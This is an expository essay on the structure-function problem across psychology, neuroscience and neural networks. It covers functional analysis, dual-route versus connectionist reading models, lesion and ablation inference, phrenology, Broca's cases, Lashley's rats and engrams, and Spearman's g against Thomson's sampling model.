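# The structure-function problem in explaining minds, brains and neural networks

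## Capacities, inner parts and how the two can fail to match

The structure-function problem is the difficulty of working out the inner parts of a complex system from what the whole system can do. It comes up in psychology and neuroscience, and more recently in research on artificial neural networks. People who explain a mind usually start from a capacity, something the whole system can do, such as understand speech or add numbers. They then posit a component structure, an inner part they think is responsible for the capacity, such as a language area or a memory store. Some of these parts exist and do roughly what their discoverers thought. Often, though, several parts share the work or one part serves many capacities, and sometimes the posited part is only another name for the capacity. Neuroscientists have looked for matches between behaviour and the brain for nearly two centuries, but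 Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska (2025) argue in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* that robust matches remain rare.

### Two ways to read a word aloud

A skilled reader of English pronounces *pint* with a long "i", although *mint*, *tint* and *lint* all have a short one. The same reader can also pronounce the non-word *slint*. What kind of inner organisation allows both?

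One answer is the dual-route theory, which Coltheart (2006) defends in *Dual route and connectionist models of reading*. On the first route, the reader looks up the whole word in a mental lexicon, which stores known words and their pronunciations. On the second, the reader applies rules that turn letters into sounds, from left to right. Either route gives the correct pronunciation of a regular word such as *maid*. The reader needs the lexicon for *said*, because the rules would make it rhyme with *maid*, and needs the rules for an invented word such as *biddle*, which isn't in the lexicon. It can seem that no single mechanism could handle both *said* and *biddle*.

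A single pathway can in fact handle both irregular words such as *pint* and invented words. Connectionist models are networks of simple units in which many units together represent each word and each unit helps represent many words. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes a network that David Plaut and colleagues trained in 1996 on 2,998 one-syllable words. It had a single pathway from spelling to sound, and it learned to pronounce every word in the set correctly and to read invented words about as well as healthy adults do. The wider theory, the triangle model, adds a second pathway through meaning, but the network did not need it to pronounce *pint* correctly.

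According to *The reading brain* (Ghuman, Fiez and Boring, 2026), these two models still dominate theories of reading. Someone who hears a reader say "pint" cannot tell which model is closer to the truth. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that the evidence does not single out one explanation.

### Functional analysis

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, gave a now classic account of how such explanations work. One explains a capacity by breaking it into other capacities whose organised exercise amounts to exercising the first. "Organised" means that one could write the arrangement as a program or flow chart. An assembly line, for example, can turn out its product because each worker or machine can do one limited task and the tasks are done in the right order.

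A component's function is then whichever of its abilities the explanation relies on. More exactly, a part *x* has the function of doing *F* in a system *s*, relative to an analysis *A* of some capacity of *s*, if and only if *x* can do *F* in *s* and *A* adequately accounts for that capacity partly by appeal to *x*'s ability to do *F*. A part's function can therefore differ between analyses. The heart's function is pumping in an account of how blood carries oxygen around the body, but it would be thumping if a psychologist explained some mental response by the sound of the heartbeat.

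Cummins allows the simpler capacities to belong either to a system's components or to the whole system. A recipe, for example, breaks baking a cake down into steps such as stirring, but the whole cook does the stirring. Assigning each step to a physical part is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

That claim can go wrong even where the steps do belong to parts, because different parts can do the same job. Something must circulate the blood, but "one cannot deduce hearts from circulation", since surgeons can install an artificial pump. A part can also have a function without being necessary. The left kidney removes waste from the blood, but a healthy right kidney would remove the waste without it. Anyone who tested the left kidney by removing it would wrongly conclude that it does nothing.

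Cummins also argued that an analysis explains more when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the original one and different from it in kind, because the way they are organised then has to account for more. An analysis that traces a machine's ability to solve logic problems to its ability to store ones and zeros therefore explains a lot. One that traces reading to an inner reader explains as little as possible, because the inner reader must already be able to read.

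### Empty explanations and testable ones

Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673) contains a well-known example of the inner-reader mistake. A candidate for a medical degree says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", or power to cause sleep, and the examiners applaud. His answer is true, but it only repeats the observation. Explaining reading by a "reading module" has the same defect if the only reason to posit the module is that people can read.

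Some terms that only repeat observations are legitimate, however. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948), in *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*, separated two kinds of theoretical term that psychologists had been confusing. An intervening variable only summarises relations among observations. In their example, stating a wire's electrical resistance just means stating how many amperes will flow for a given number of volts. A hypothetical construct, such as the electron, is an entity or process that is supposed to exist. Observations support statements about electrons, but those statements also have a "surplus meaning" that goes beyond the observations.

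They worked the difference out on "habit strength", a quantity from Clark Hull's theory of learning:

habit strength = M(1 − e^(−kw)) · e^(−jt) · e^(−ut′) · (1 − e^(−iN))

Here *w* is the amount of reward, *t* its delay, *t′* the mismatch in time between stimulus and response, and *N* the number of rewards; the other letters are constants. The experimenter can measure all four variables. One could group and name the terms differently, and MacCorquodale and Meehl count 15 equivalent sets of intervening variables that the equation would allow. If habit strength means no more than this product, it makes no sense to accept the data and deny that habit strength exists. If it means some change in the nervous system, the theory could be false even if the equation fits perfectly.

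Problems arise when a term shifts from one kind to the other. Theorists may introduce Freud's libido as a general name for sexual needs, then say that it flows, gets dammed up and turns into anxiety, adding each property when a puzzling case calls for it. MacCorquodale and Meehl accepted unobservable entities, which are common in physics, but asked that a construct's properties be stated openly and be compatible with other knowledge, especially with the science one level down. A libido that literally flows does not meet the second requirement, because nervous tissue has no pipes to carry it.

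No further experiment bears on an intervening variable, because it cannot be wrong if the data are right. A hypothetical construct could still be wrong, but only if it implies something the original data leave open. A posited structure is therefore testable when it predicts something beyond the capacity it was introduced to explain. Even the dormitive virtue could have been tested if the candidate had added that a single ingredient, separated from the rest of the opium, would still cause sleep. Chemists later isolated morphine, an ingredient that does this.

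The dual-route theory also makes a prediction that does not follow from the mere ability to read irregular words. If one route converts letters to sounds from left to right, an irregular spelling should slow readers down more when it comes early in the word. Coltheart reports this pattern, with a large delay for *chef*, a smaller one for *sown* and none for *steak*. A connectionist model that processed all the letters at once did not reproduce it. Coltheart helped to build the dual-route model and is not a neutral judge, but the prediction was a risky one. Models of reading can also be tested on timing. *Using Monte-Carlo simulation to test predictions* (2024) points out that the triangle model predicts very early access to a word's meaning, whereas a model with separate word stores allows meaning to interact with sound only late.

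### Four kinds of mapping

Even if the parts are real, they can relate to capacities in four ways. In the table, the boat example comes from *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* (2010) and the cup example from *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (2020).

| Parts to capacities | Example | What happens if one part goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-to-one | The only station on a car assembly line that fits windscreens, and it does nothing else | Cars lack windscreens and are otherwise complete |
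| One-to-many | A tongue, which tastes food and also shapes speech | Several capacities suffer together |
| Many-to-one | Sails and oars, either of which can move a boat | The boat still moves |
| Many-to-many | Two hands, either of which can lift a cup and both of which do much else | The cup still goes up, but other skills may suffer |

Phrenology, the nineteenth-century doctrine that each mental faculty has its own organ in the brain, assumed the first row throughout.

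Degeneracy occurs when structurally different elements "perform the same function or yield the same output", a definition Seghier and Price (2018) adopt in *Interpreting and Utilising Intersubject Variability in Brain Function*. The boat with sails and oars is degenerate, while a boat with two identical engines is merely redundant. Ozkirli and colleagues note that the genetic code is degenerate in a strict sense, because 64 three-letter codons specify only 20 amino acids. For example, UCU, UCC, UCA and UCG all yield serine.

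Degeneracy can exist within one person, who has two ways of doing a task, or between people who each do it differently. Reading aloud is an example of both. Seghier and Price point out that a reader can recognise a familiar word whole or sound it out, and that how much the reader relies on each method depends partly on how they were taught to read.

Many parts can also serve one capacity jointly, each doing a different share of the work. Losing any one part may then stop the whole performance, which looks just like losing a single part dedicated to that capacity.

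### What damage can show

The oldest way to find out what a part does is to see what is lost without it. When a patient loses a capacity after a lesion, which is damage to a part of the brain, the lesion inference concludes that the damaged part contributes to that capacity. This inference can miss parts that contribute to a capacity because of degeneracy, where different sets of regions can each support the same task. Seghier and Price imagine a task that either of two sets, X and Y, can support. A patient who has lost only one set can still do the task, so a deficit appears only in patients who have lost both.

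Davies sets out three assumptions behind inferences from patients to the normal mind. Modularity is the assumption that the mind consists of somewhat independent components. Subtractivity is the assumption that damage removes or impairs components without adding new ones or rearranging the others. Universality is the assumption that all neurologically healthy people have the same components. A major reorganisation of the brain after an injury would violate subtractivity, and degeneracy between people casts doubt on universality.

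A patient who fails one task but manages another shows a single dissociation. This suggests that the tasks depend on different parts, provided that they make equal demands on whatever they share. If they don't, the failed task may simply be harder. For example, damage to a single part used for all words could leave a patient able to read common words but not rare ones.

In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a stronger pattern, the double dissociation. Patient A performs normally on Task I and badly on Task II, while patient B, with damage elsewhere, does the reverse. A difference in difficulty can hardly explain both results, because each task would have to be harder than the other. Later researchers who cared more about how the mind is organised than where it is located dropped the requirement that the patients have damage in different places.

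In the 1960s, memory researchers thought that everything entered long-term memory through the short-term store. This theory fit a patient known as HM, who could repeat six digits in order but could not commit new events to long-term memory. A later patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits, yet learned new material normally. When the psychologist Tim Shallice heard of the case, he said it was theoretically impossible. KF's case led researchers to favour models with a separate way into long-term memory.

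Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes two patients with opposite reading problems. KT, who had surface dyslexia, read every regular word and every invented word but only 47% of irregular ones. WB, who had phonological dyslexia, read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. On the dual-route theory, KT had lost the lexical route and WB had lost the rules.

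Yet a double dissociation can arise in a single system. This can happen if, as damage increases, performance on Task I stays high and then drops sharply, while performance on Task II declines steadily. A mildly injured patient might score 95% on Task I and 70% on Task II, and a severely injured one 10% and 20%. Each does better on a different task, but the patients differ only in how much damage they have. Shallice's remedy was to compare the patients with each other on each task, requiring one to do better on Task I and the other to do better on Task II. This rules out different degrees of damage to one shared resource, but a double dissociation can still occur without separate modules. For example, one person may have a blind patch 9 degrees from the centre of vision and another a patch at 15 degrees. Each can see where the other cannot, but the two places belong to one continuous field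 and nobody would call them separate modules.

The triangle model can also account for KT and WB. Surface dyslexia may follow damage to the pathway through meaning, which some readers have come to rely on for irregular words, and phonological dyslexia may follow damage to the pathway from spelling to sound. Some patients who have lost much of their knowledge of meanings still read irregular words well. The model's defenders reply that patients differ in how much they relied on meaning before losing that knowledge. Davies concludes that a double dissociation supports separate parts only while they are the best available explanation for it, and that someone may think of a better one.

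### Artificial networks and experiments on them

An artificial neural network allows the same kind of experiment on a system whose every part is open to inspection. It consists of units, or neurons, which are simple calculations and not cells. The number that a neuron produces for a given input is its activation. Neurons stand in layers, and connections carry activations from one layer to the next. Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies whatever passes along it. In the networks that Bullinaria describes, neuron *i* computes

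activation of i = σ(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ)

where *aⱼ* is the activation of neuron *j* in the layer before, *wᵢⱼ* is the weight of the connection between them, and σ squashes the sum into the range from 0 to 1.

A program sets the weights during training. It feeds the network examples, measures the error *E* in the output and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error: Δwᵢⱼ = −η ∂E/∂wᵢⱼ, where η sets the step size. The network uses the same weights for all words, so training on one word affects others. In Bullinaria's reading network, extra training on *dint* reduced the error on *tint*, training on *pint* increased it, and training on *comb* had little effect.

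Most large language models are transformers, networks that take in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. They contain attention heads as well as layers of neurons. At each position in the text, a head calculates how relevant each earlier position is and brings in information from those positions in proportion to their relevance.

Ablation in a neural network is the counterpart of a lesion in a brain. The experimenter removes a part, or fixes its activation at zero or at its average value, and observes what the network can no longer do. In 1995, Plaut ablated a network that read words by way of their meaning, to test the reasoning behind double dissociations. Davies reports that removing 20% of the connections leading from the spelling units mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while removing 70% of the connections in a loop that refined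 the meaning impaired the reading of concrete words more than abstract ones. All the connections took part in reading both kinds of word, so the network had no module for either.

Bullinaria accepts the result but thinks the dispute is largely about the word "module", since the two sites contributed unequally to the two kinds of word. He also warns that in small networks a single neuron can matter so much that random damage produces convincing double dissociations, which disappear in larger networks trained on the same task. Avoiding this artefact can require tens or even hundreds of times as many neurons in the middle layer as the task strictly needs.

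Activation patching is a gentler intervention than ablation because it replaces a part's activity with activity the network produced on another input. An experimenter could record one neuron's activation while a reading network processes *pint*, then replace the neuron's activation with that value while the network processes *mint*. If the output moves from a short "i" towards a long one, the neuron's activity helps determine the vowel, and the size of the shift measures how much it contributes for that pair of words.

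## Phrenology, Broca's area and Lashley's rats

### Gall's organs

Franz Joseph Gall (1758–1828), a German physician who worked in Vienna and later in Paris, made the first large attempt to give each mental power its own place in the brain. *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum* (Eling and Finger, 2019) explains that he wanted practical faculties such as music or mathematics, each with its own kind of perception and its own memory. Philosophers had usually divided the mind into general powers such as perception, memory and judgement, which Gall thought were the wrong units. His division would explain why a person can excel at painting portraits and be poor at arithmetic. He eventually settled on 27 faculties and assigned each one an "organ", a distinct piece of tissue on both sides of the brain.

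The idea seems to have started at school. According to *The Pseudoscience of Phrenology*, Gall recalled that classmates with a good memory for words often had bulging eyes, and he concluded that part of the frontal lobes must be devoted to verbal memory. He later applied the same reasoning to other extreme cases, including criminals, the insane and gifted musicians. He looked for a feature their heads shared and placed the corresponding organ underneath it. To infer a faculty from the shape of a head, he had to assume that a stronger faculty has a larger organ and that a larger organ pushes the skull outwards.

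This procedure doesn't determine how many faculties there are. In *Franz Joseph Gall's non‐cortical faculties and their organs*, Eling and Finger (2019) compare published notes on Gall's early theory. One account from 1802 lists 22 faculties, and one from 1804 lists 30. Some early lists include a "vital force" in the brainstem and an organ for choosing food, which Gall later dropped.

Gall never gave up his claim that the organ of the reproductive drive was the cerebellum, at the back of the head above the neck. He pointed out that stallions have thicker necks than geldings, and that males generally have thicker necks than females. He once supported a young widow during convulsions that ended in sexual release, and felt heat and a large protuberance at the nape of her neck. Some anatomists doubted that anyone could judge the size of a cerebellum from outside the head. Gall replied that he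 could by measuring the distance between the bony lumps behind the ears.

Gall did sometimes make predictions that could have failed. On hearing a woman shout obscenities in a hospital he had never visited, he said he would renounce all his opinions if the back of her skull was not remarkably large, and by his own account it was. But he also explained away cases that went against him. In 1805 he examined the prisoners at Torgau, in Saxony, and found only four heads with the very unfavourable shape he expected of criminals. According to *An Account of Dr. Gall's System of Craniology*, a report from the period, he said that early education and a suitable profession might have saved the four, and that many of the others were in prison for sexual offences that Austria and Prussia punished less severely. One man with a favourable head had only made seditious speeches and defied his superiors.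 Gall found that he had a prominent organ of steadiness, which he said often degenerates into obstinacy.

Phrenologists, as Gall's followers called themselves, also allowed one organ to offset another. If a gentle person had a large organ of destructiveness, they could say that the person's organ of benevolence was even larger. In a well-known anecdote, Gall's former assistant Johann Spurzheim is told that Descartes had a small forehead, where the reasoning organs were supposed to be, and he answers that Descartes was perhaps not so great a thinker after all.

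Gall's organs were hypothetical constructs, and they were testable at first, because a bump on the head can be observed separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. But phrenologists made excuses for the cases that didn't fit. Each excuse may be reasonable on its own, but together they meant that almost any combination of head and character would fit the theory.

The French physiologist Pierre Flourens gathered a different kind of evidence by removing parts of the brains of animals, mainly birds. He found that the cerebellum coordinates movement. Gall answered that surgical removal was too imprecise and led to misguided conclusions. This is sometimes a fair complaint about lesions, but Gall did not hold his own method to the same standard.

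### A test with 5,724 heads

Parker Jones, Alfaro-Almagro and Jbabdi (2018), in *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology*, finally tested phrenology's claims about bumps on the head properly. They used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of 5,724 people aged 45 to 78 from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Researchers normally keep only the brain from such scans, but for their main analysis Parker Jones and colleagues kept only the outer surface of the head. They aligned all the heads to a common template, calculated how sharply the scalp curved outwards or inwards at 40,962 points, and averaged the curvature over patches about half as wide as a fingertip.

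The researchers matched 23 of Gall's 27 faculties to answers and test scores that UK Biobank already held. They used the number of sexual partners as a measure of the reproductive drive, beef consumption for the faculty of murder and carnivorousness, and the number of vehicles in the household for larceny and the sense of property. For verbal memory, they used the number of words beginning with "s" that a person could produce in a minute. They left 12 of the 23 measures, mostly occupations such as poet or banker, out of the results because they applied to too few people.

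For the rest, they tested at every point whether curvature was associated with the measure, allowing for age and sex. With so many points, some would show an association by chance, so they set a stricter threshold. They found no statistically significant effects. The strongest non-significant association with number of sexual partners was near the front of the head, whereas phrenologists had put the corresponding organ at the back.

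The matching was partly a joke, as the researchers admit, and a failure to find a link between head shape and beef-eating is little evidence for or against a faculty of murder. Their other test is more damaging to phrenology because it does not depend on the choice of faculties. They compared the curvature of the scalp with how tightly the brain underneath was folded, and found that the folding explained very little of the curvature. If bumps on the head don't reflect the shape of the brain, nobody can use them to find the organ for any faculty.

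None of this counts against the broader idea that different parts of the brain do different things. Parker Jones and colleagues quote an 1815 reviewer who dismissed phrenology as "thorough quackery" and also rejected specialised brain parts, arguing that patients had lost pieces of almost every region of the brain without the slightest effect on their intellect. He was right to reject phrenology's claims about bumps on the skull, but wrong to conclude that the brain has no specialised parts.

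### Broca's two patients

In 1861, scholars in Paris were still arguing over the phrenologists' claim that language depends on the frontal lobes. That year the surgeon Paul Broca met a 51-year-old patient named Leborgne, who for many years had been able to say only the syllable "tan". Leborgne could vary his intonation and used expressive gestures, and Broca believed he understood what people said. Leborgne died a few days after they met, and at the autopsy Broca found damage on the surface of the left frontal lobe.

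Broca relied on more than the co-occurrence of a lesion and a deficit, because Leborgne had other neurological problems and other damage. Dronkers, Plaisant and colleagues (2007) reconstruct his reasoning in *Paul Broca’s historic cases*. Leborgne's illness had progressed, and the loss of speech was his most persistent deficit. The most obvious damage was in the inferior frontal gyrus, a fold low on the side of the frontal lobe. Broca concluded that the disease had begun there and that the damage there had therefore caused the loss of speech.

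A few months later Broca examined Lelong, an 84-year-old who could say only five words after a stroke. Lelong's brain had a lesion in about the same place. Broca wrote that this fold "seems indispensable to the exercise of the faculty of articulate language". Within four years he had collected more cases and noticed that most of the lesions were on the left. The location he identified contradicted the later phrenologists, who had put the organ of language below the eye.

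Broca chose to preserve both brains in alcohol and give them to a museum rather than dissect them, so he could describe the surface in detail but could not tell how deep the damage went. Dronkers and colleagues scanned both brains with MRI. In Leborgne's, the disease had completely destroyed the insula, a region of cortex hidden beneath the surface, along with much of the tissue deeper inside. His left hemisphere was in places only half as wide as his right. It also lacked the whole superior longitudinal fasciculus, a bundle of nerve fibres that connects the front of the brain with regions further back. Lelong's damage was much smaller but also included part of this bundle.

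The two patients therefore had at least two kinds of damage in common, and either could have caused their loss of speech. The scans also showed that the region Broca identified differs from what anatomists now call "Broca's area", which is roughly the back third of the inferior frontal gyrus. The worst of Leborgne's frontal damage was further forward, and Lelong's stroke had spared much of the modern area.

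### Separating the area from its surroundings

Two patients are not enough to show which damage caused the symptoms, and more patients of the same kind would not help much. A stroke kills the tissue that a blocked artery supplies, and the arteries that supply Broca's area also supply its neighbours, so a stroke tends to damage them together. To separate their effects, researchers need patients in whom the amount of damage to each region varies independently.

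In *Damage to Broca's area does not contribute to long-term speech production outcome* (2021), Gajardo-Vidal, Lorca-Puls and colleagues studied 134 people who had had strokes in and around the left frontal lobe. They estimated what percentage of each of nine regions the stroke had destroyed. Each patient also had a minute to describe a picture aloud, and received a score for the description's content, grammar and speed.

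Considered alone, damage to the rear half of Broca's area (area 44) was associated with worse speech. Once the researchers accounted for damage to neighbouring regions, only damage to the front part of the arcuate fasciculus still predicted poor speech. About 79% of the apparent effect of damage to area 44 came from damage to these fibres in the same patients. They belong to the same system of fibres that Leborgne and Lelong had lost.

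They also compared three small groups with lesions of similar size. A score of 60 or below counts as impaired.

| Main damage | Patients | Average speech score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Area 44, fibres mostly spared | 7 | 62.9 |
| Fibres, area 44 mostly spared | 7 | 55.4 |
| Both | 8 | 55.5 |

Patients with damage to area 44 spoke better than those with damage to the fibres. This counts against a possible defence of Broca, that the fibres matter only because they connect Broca's area to the rest of the brain. If that were so, destroying the area should be at least as harmful as disconnecting it.

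The groups are very small, and none of the patients had damage to Broca's area alone. The researchers tested every patient at least three months after the stroke. According to Dronkers and colleagues, people with new lesions confined to Broca's area are often mute or distort their speech for a few weeks and then recover. The area may therefore contribute to healthy speech even though other regions can take over from it. Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues accept that it has a role in the undamaged brain, but their evidence goes against Broca's description of it as "indispensable", at least in the long term.

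### Two regions under one name

Another problem with asking what Broca's area does is that it may not be a single part. For decades some researchers thought it specialised in language, while others thought it served general purposes such as working memory or controlling one's responses. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca’s Area*, scanned 40 people with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They used a localizer, a pair of tasks that picks out tissue responding more to one than to the other. People read sentences in one task and lists of invented words in the other.

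Some tissue within Broca's area responded more to the sentences, while tissue right beside it responded more to the invented words, which were harder to remember. The researchers then gave subsets of 13 to 16 people easy and hard versions of six other tasks, including arithmetic, remembering locations and suppressing an automatic response. Difficulty mostly didn't affect the response of the sentence tissue, although its portion in area 44 responded more to the hard version of two tasks that involved words or digits. The neighbouring tissue responded more to the hard version in nearly every comparison.

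Fedorenko and Blank (2020) conclude in *Broca's Area Is Not a Natural Kind* that researchers should stop making claims about Broca's area as a whole. One subregion belongs to a language network, and the other to a "multiple-demand" network that takes part in many difficult tasks. A lesion is likely to damage both, which helps explain why patients have such a mixture of problems. The earlier dispute could not be settled because the two sides were using the same name for different tissue.

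Researchers had missed the division partly because they averaged data from many people's brains. The exact position of the language tissue varies from person to person, so averaging the data at one point on a standard map can mix signals from inside one person's language network with signals from outside another's.

Much of localisation survives this criticism. *The language network as a natural kind* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) describes a set of frontal and temporal areas, usually on the left, that responds to spoken, written and signed language and is active in both understanding and producing it. Damage to these areas in adulthood causes aphasia, a loss of language abilities. But a child who has a left-hemisphere stroke early in life can develop a language network on the right with no noticeable effect on behaviour. This is very different from Gall's picture, in which each organ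 has a fixed position. The language network consists of several areas that work together, and researchers have to locate it separately in each person.

Some neuroscientists think that even this goes too far. Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, ask whether one could cut out the language network, keep it in a vat, feed it text and expect it to understand. They also call the localizer method circular, because it defines the network by its response to language and then tests the same regions for language selectivity. The method is only partly circular, because Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher used separate data to measure the responses, and nothing guaranteed that regions defined by their response to sentences would not respond to hard arithmetic. The stronger objection from Drijvers and colleagues is that averaging within a region can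 hide small groups of cells that respond to other things.

### Lashley's rats

The American psychologist Karl Lashley spent about three decades looking for the place where the brain stores what an animal has learned, and came close to concluding that there is no such place. He described his best-known experiments in *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929). Lashley destroyed part of each rat's cortex, the outer layer of the brain, varying the amount and location from rat to rat. He trained some rats after the operation to run through a maze for food, and counted how often they entered a blind alley. He trained others before the operation to see how much they remembered afterwards. At the end he examined each brain to calculate what percentage of the cortex he had destroyed.

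The more cortex a rat had lost, the more errors it tended to make. In the hardest maze, which had eight blind alleys, the correlation between the percentage of cortex destroyed and the number of errors was about 0.75 (1 would be perfect), but it was much weaker in the simplest maze. The location of the damage seemed to matter little, since lesions of similar size had similar effects wherever they were. Knife cuts that separated one area of the cortex from another also did surprisingly little harm.

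Lashley drew two principles from these results. Equipotentiality is the ability of any intact part of an area to carry out the functions of the whole area. Mass action limits this ability, so performance falls in proportion to the amount of tissue destroyed, regardless of which tissue it is. Lashley did not think all parts of the cortex were interchangeable for every purpose. When he removed the visual cortex at the back of the brain, rats forgot how to choose the brighter of two alleys, although they could relearn it. His principles applied within such areas and, for complex tasks such as the maze, to the cortex as a whole.

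Walter Hunter, another American psychologist, objected in 1930 that a rat can find its way through a maze by sight, touch, smell and the feel of its own movements. A small lesion may remove only one of these sources of information, while a large lesion removes several. Suppose that the cortex has five equal regions, that three of them each process a different sense, and that losing any of the three adds 20 errors. Averaged over all possible positions, a lesion of one region would add 12 errors, a lesion of two would add 24, and the loss of all five would add 60. Errors would rise in proportion to the damage, as mass action predicts, even though each sense was processed in its own region.

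In 1943 Lashley answered Hunter by reporting that rats already blind when they learned a maze still lost the habit after he removed their visual cortex. Loss of sight cannot explain this, so the visual cortex must do something else that helps in a maze, and the simplest version of Hunter's objection fails. But a region that serves both vision and some other part of maze running is still specialised, even though it has more than one function.

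A more basic limitation of the lesions is that they remove whatever cells lie in one place. Suppose the memory of a maze is held by 1,000 specific cells scattered evenly through the cortex. Destroying any tenth of the cortex would kill about 100 of them, and destroying half would kill about 500. The memory would fade with the size of the lesion and hardly depend on its position. Lashley's method therefore could not distinguish a memory held by scattered specific cells from one that no specific cells hold, since one would expect his results in either case.

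Lashley had also studied mainly the cortex and maze learning. In 1984 David McCormick and Richard Thompson reported a much more local result in the cerebellum, where Gall had placed the sex drive. Rabbits had learned to blink at a tone that was always followed by a puff of air to the eye. Destroying a small region on one side of the cerebellum abolished the learned blink on that side, though the rabbits still blinked at the puff itself.

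### Finding the cells that hold a memory

To test for scattered cells, neuroscientists have to select them by what they did during learning instead of by where they are, and they can now do this. They call the lasting physical change that stores a memory an "engram", a word the German zoologist Richard Semon coined in 1904. Engram cells are neurons that were active during learning, changed as a result, and bring the memory back when they are active again.

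Jin-Hee Han, Sheena Josselyn and colleagues, in *Selective Erasure of a Fear Memory* (2009), killed such cells in mice. They first raised the level of the protein CREB in a scattered minority of neurons in the lateral amygdala, a region important for fear. This made those neurons more likely to take part in storing a new memory. The mice then learned to fear a tone that came with a shock. When the researchers killed only the neurons with extra CREB, the mice largely stopped freezing at the tone. Killing a similar number of other neurons in the same region had no such effect, so the result depended on which neurons died.

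In 2012, Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues did the opposite experiment and switched a memory on. They engineered mice so that neurons in part of the hippocampus, a structure beneath the cortex, made a light-sensitive protein when highly active. A drug in the food blocked this labelling. The researchers took the mice off the drug, gave them shocks in one chamber, and put them back on the drug, so that the neurons active during that experience carried the protein. Later they put the mice in a different chamber, where nothing bad had ever happened. When the researchers shone light into the hippocampus, the mice froze, a sign of fear. Mice labelled in the same way but without shocks did not freeze.

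A year later the group used the method to create a false memory. They labelled the neurons that were active while mice were in a harmless chamber, then reactivated them with light while shocking the mice somewhere else. The mice later froze in the harmless chamber, though they had never been shocked there.

These experiments tested fear memories, which a mouse can form in minutes, whereas Lashley's rats practised mazes over many trials. Artificial light also makes the labelled cells fire together in a way they probably never do in ordinary recall. The experiments still show that specific cells can hold a memory without filling a region that a surgeon could remove. Lashley was right that memories can be widely spread. In 2022, Dheeraj Roy and colleagues reported that 117 of the 247 regions they examined in the mouse brain probably held part of the engram for a single fear memory. Reactivating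 the cells in several of these regions at once produced stronger recall than reactivating those in one.

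## The general factor of intelligence, in people and in language models

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be quick at arithmetic and good at spotting the rule in a series of shapes, although these tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern, in which nearly all the correlations between mental tests are positive, the positive manifold. Many psychologists have concluded that a single capacity, general intelligence, affects performance on all the tests. The first argument for general intelligence relied entirely on rankings and test scores, whereas Gall and Broca had examined heads and brains.

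### Spearman's step from correlations to g

The English psychologist Charles Spearman made that argument in 1904. He compared how pupils at a preparatory school ranked in four subjects, in music, and in telling apart two tones of nearly the same pitch. All 15 correlations were positive, from 0.40 between pitch and music to 0.83 between classics and French. They were also orderly. Classics correlated more strongly than English with every other measure, and by a fairly constant ratio:

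| Other measure | Correlation with classics | Correlation with English | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1.24 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1.09 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.54 | 1.22 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.51 | 1.24 |

Spearman proposed that all these activities draw to different degrees on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", which he later called *g*. In modern notation, a person's score on test *i* is

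xᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ

where *g* is the person's level on the general factor, λᵢ is the test's loading, or how strongly it depends on *g*, and *eᵢ* is whatever affects that test alone. Suppose that scores and *g* all have a variance of 1. Two tests then have only *g* in common, so the correlation between them is the product of their loadings, λ₁λ₂. This explains the constant ratio. If one divides test 1's correlation with any third test by test 2's correlation with it, the third test's loading cancels out and leaves λ₁/λ₂.

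Factor analysis is the family of methods that grew out of this idea. A computer searches for the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations and calculates how much of the variation in scores the factor accounts for. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a single dimension typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human test scores.

Krakauer distinguishes two meanings of *g*. Psychometric *g* is the statistical pattern, and psychological *g* is a single cause that is supposed to produce it, such as the "mental energy" that Spearman suggested. In MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms, psychometric *g* is an intervening variable and psychological *g* is a hypothetical construct. The dispute is about whether the pattern, which nobody seriously doubts, is evidence of such a cause.

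### The same correlations without a general factor

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed that many small causes can produce the same pattern. Suppose the mind contains *N* small elements, such as habits, pieces of knowledge or nerve connections. People differ on every element, and a person's level on one is unrelated to their level on the rest. Each test draws on a random share *p* of the elements, and a person's score is the sum of their levels on those elements.

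If each element has a variance of 1, the variance of test 1 is simply the number of elements it uses, p₁N, and the variance of test 2 is p₂N. The chance that both tests use a given element is p₁p₂, so they have about p₁p₂N elements in common, and this number is their covariance. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

r₁₂ = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂) = √p₁ × √p₂

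A single general factor predicts that the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, λ₁ × λ₂. The sampling model predicts the same correlation if each test's loading is the square root of the share of elements it samples. For example, with 10,000 elements, three tests that sample shares of 0.36, 0.49 and 0.64 would have loadings of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8.

| Shares of the two tests | Elements in common | Correlation | Product of loadings |
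| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.36 and 0.49 | 1,764 | 0.42 | 0.6 × 0.7 |
| 0.36 and 0.64 | 2,304 | 0.48 | 0.6 × 0.8 |
| 0.49 and 0.64 | 3,136 | 0.56 | 0.7 × 0.8 |

A psychologist who analysed these scores would find a general factor, although no general element exists. Some elements appear in all three tests by chance, but they do not produce the general factor. If ten tests each drew on half of the 10,000 elements, every pair would correlate at 0.5, yet only about 10 elements would belong to all ten tests. Those 10 would account for 0.2% of the variance in each test.

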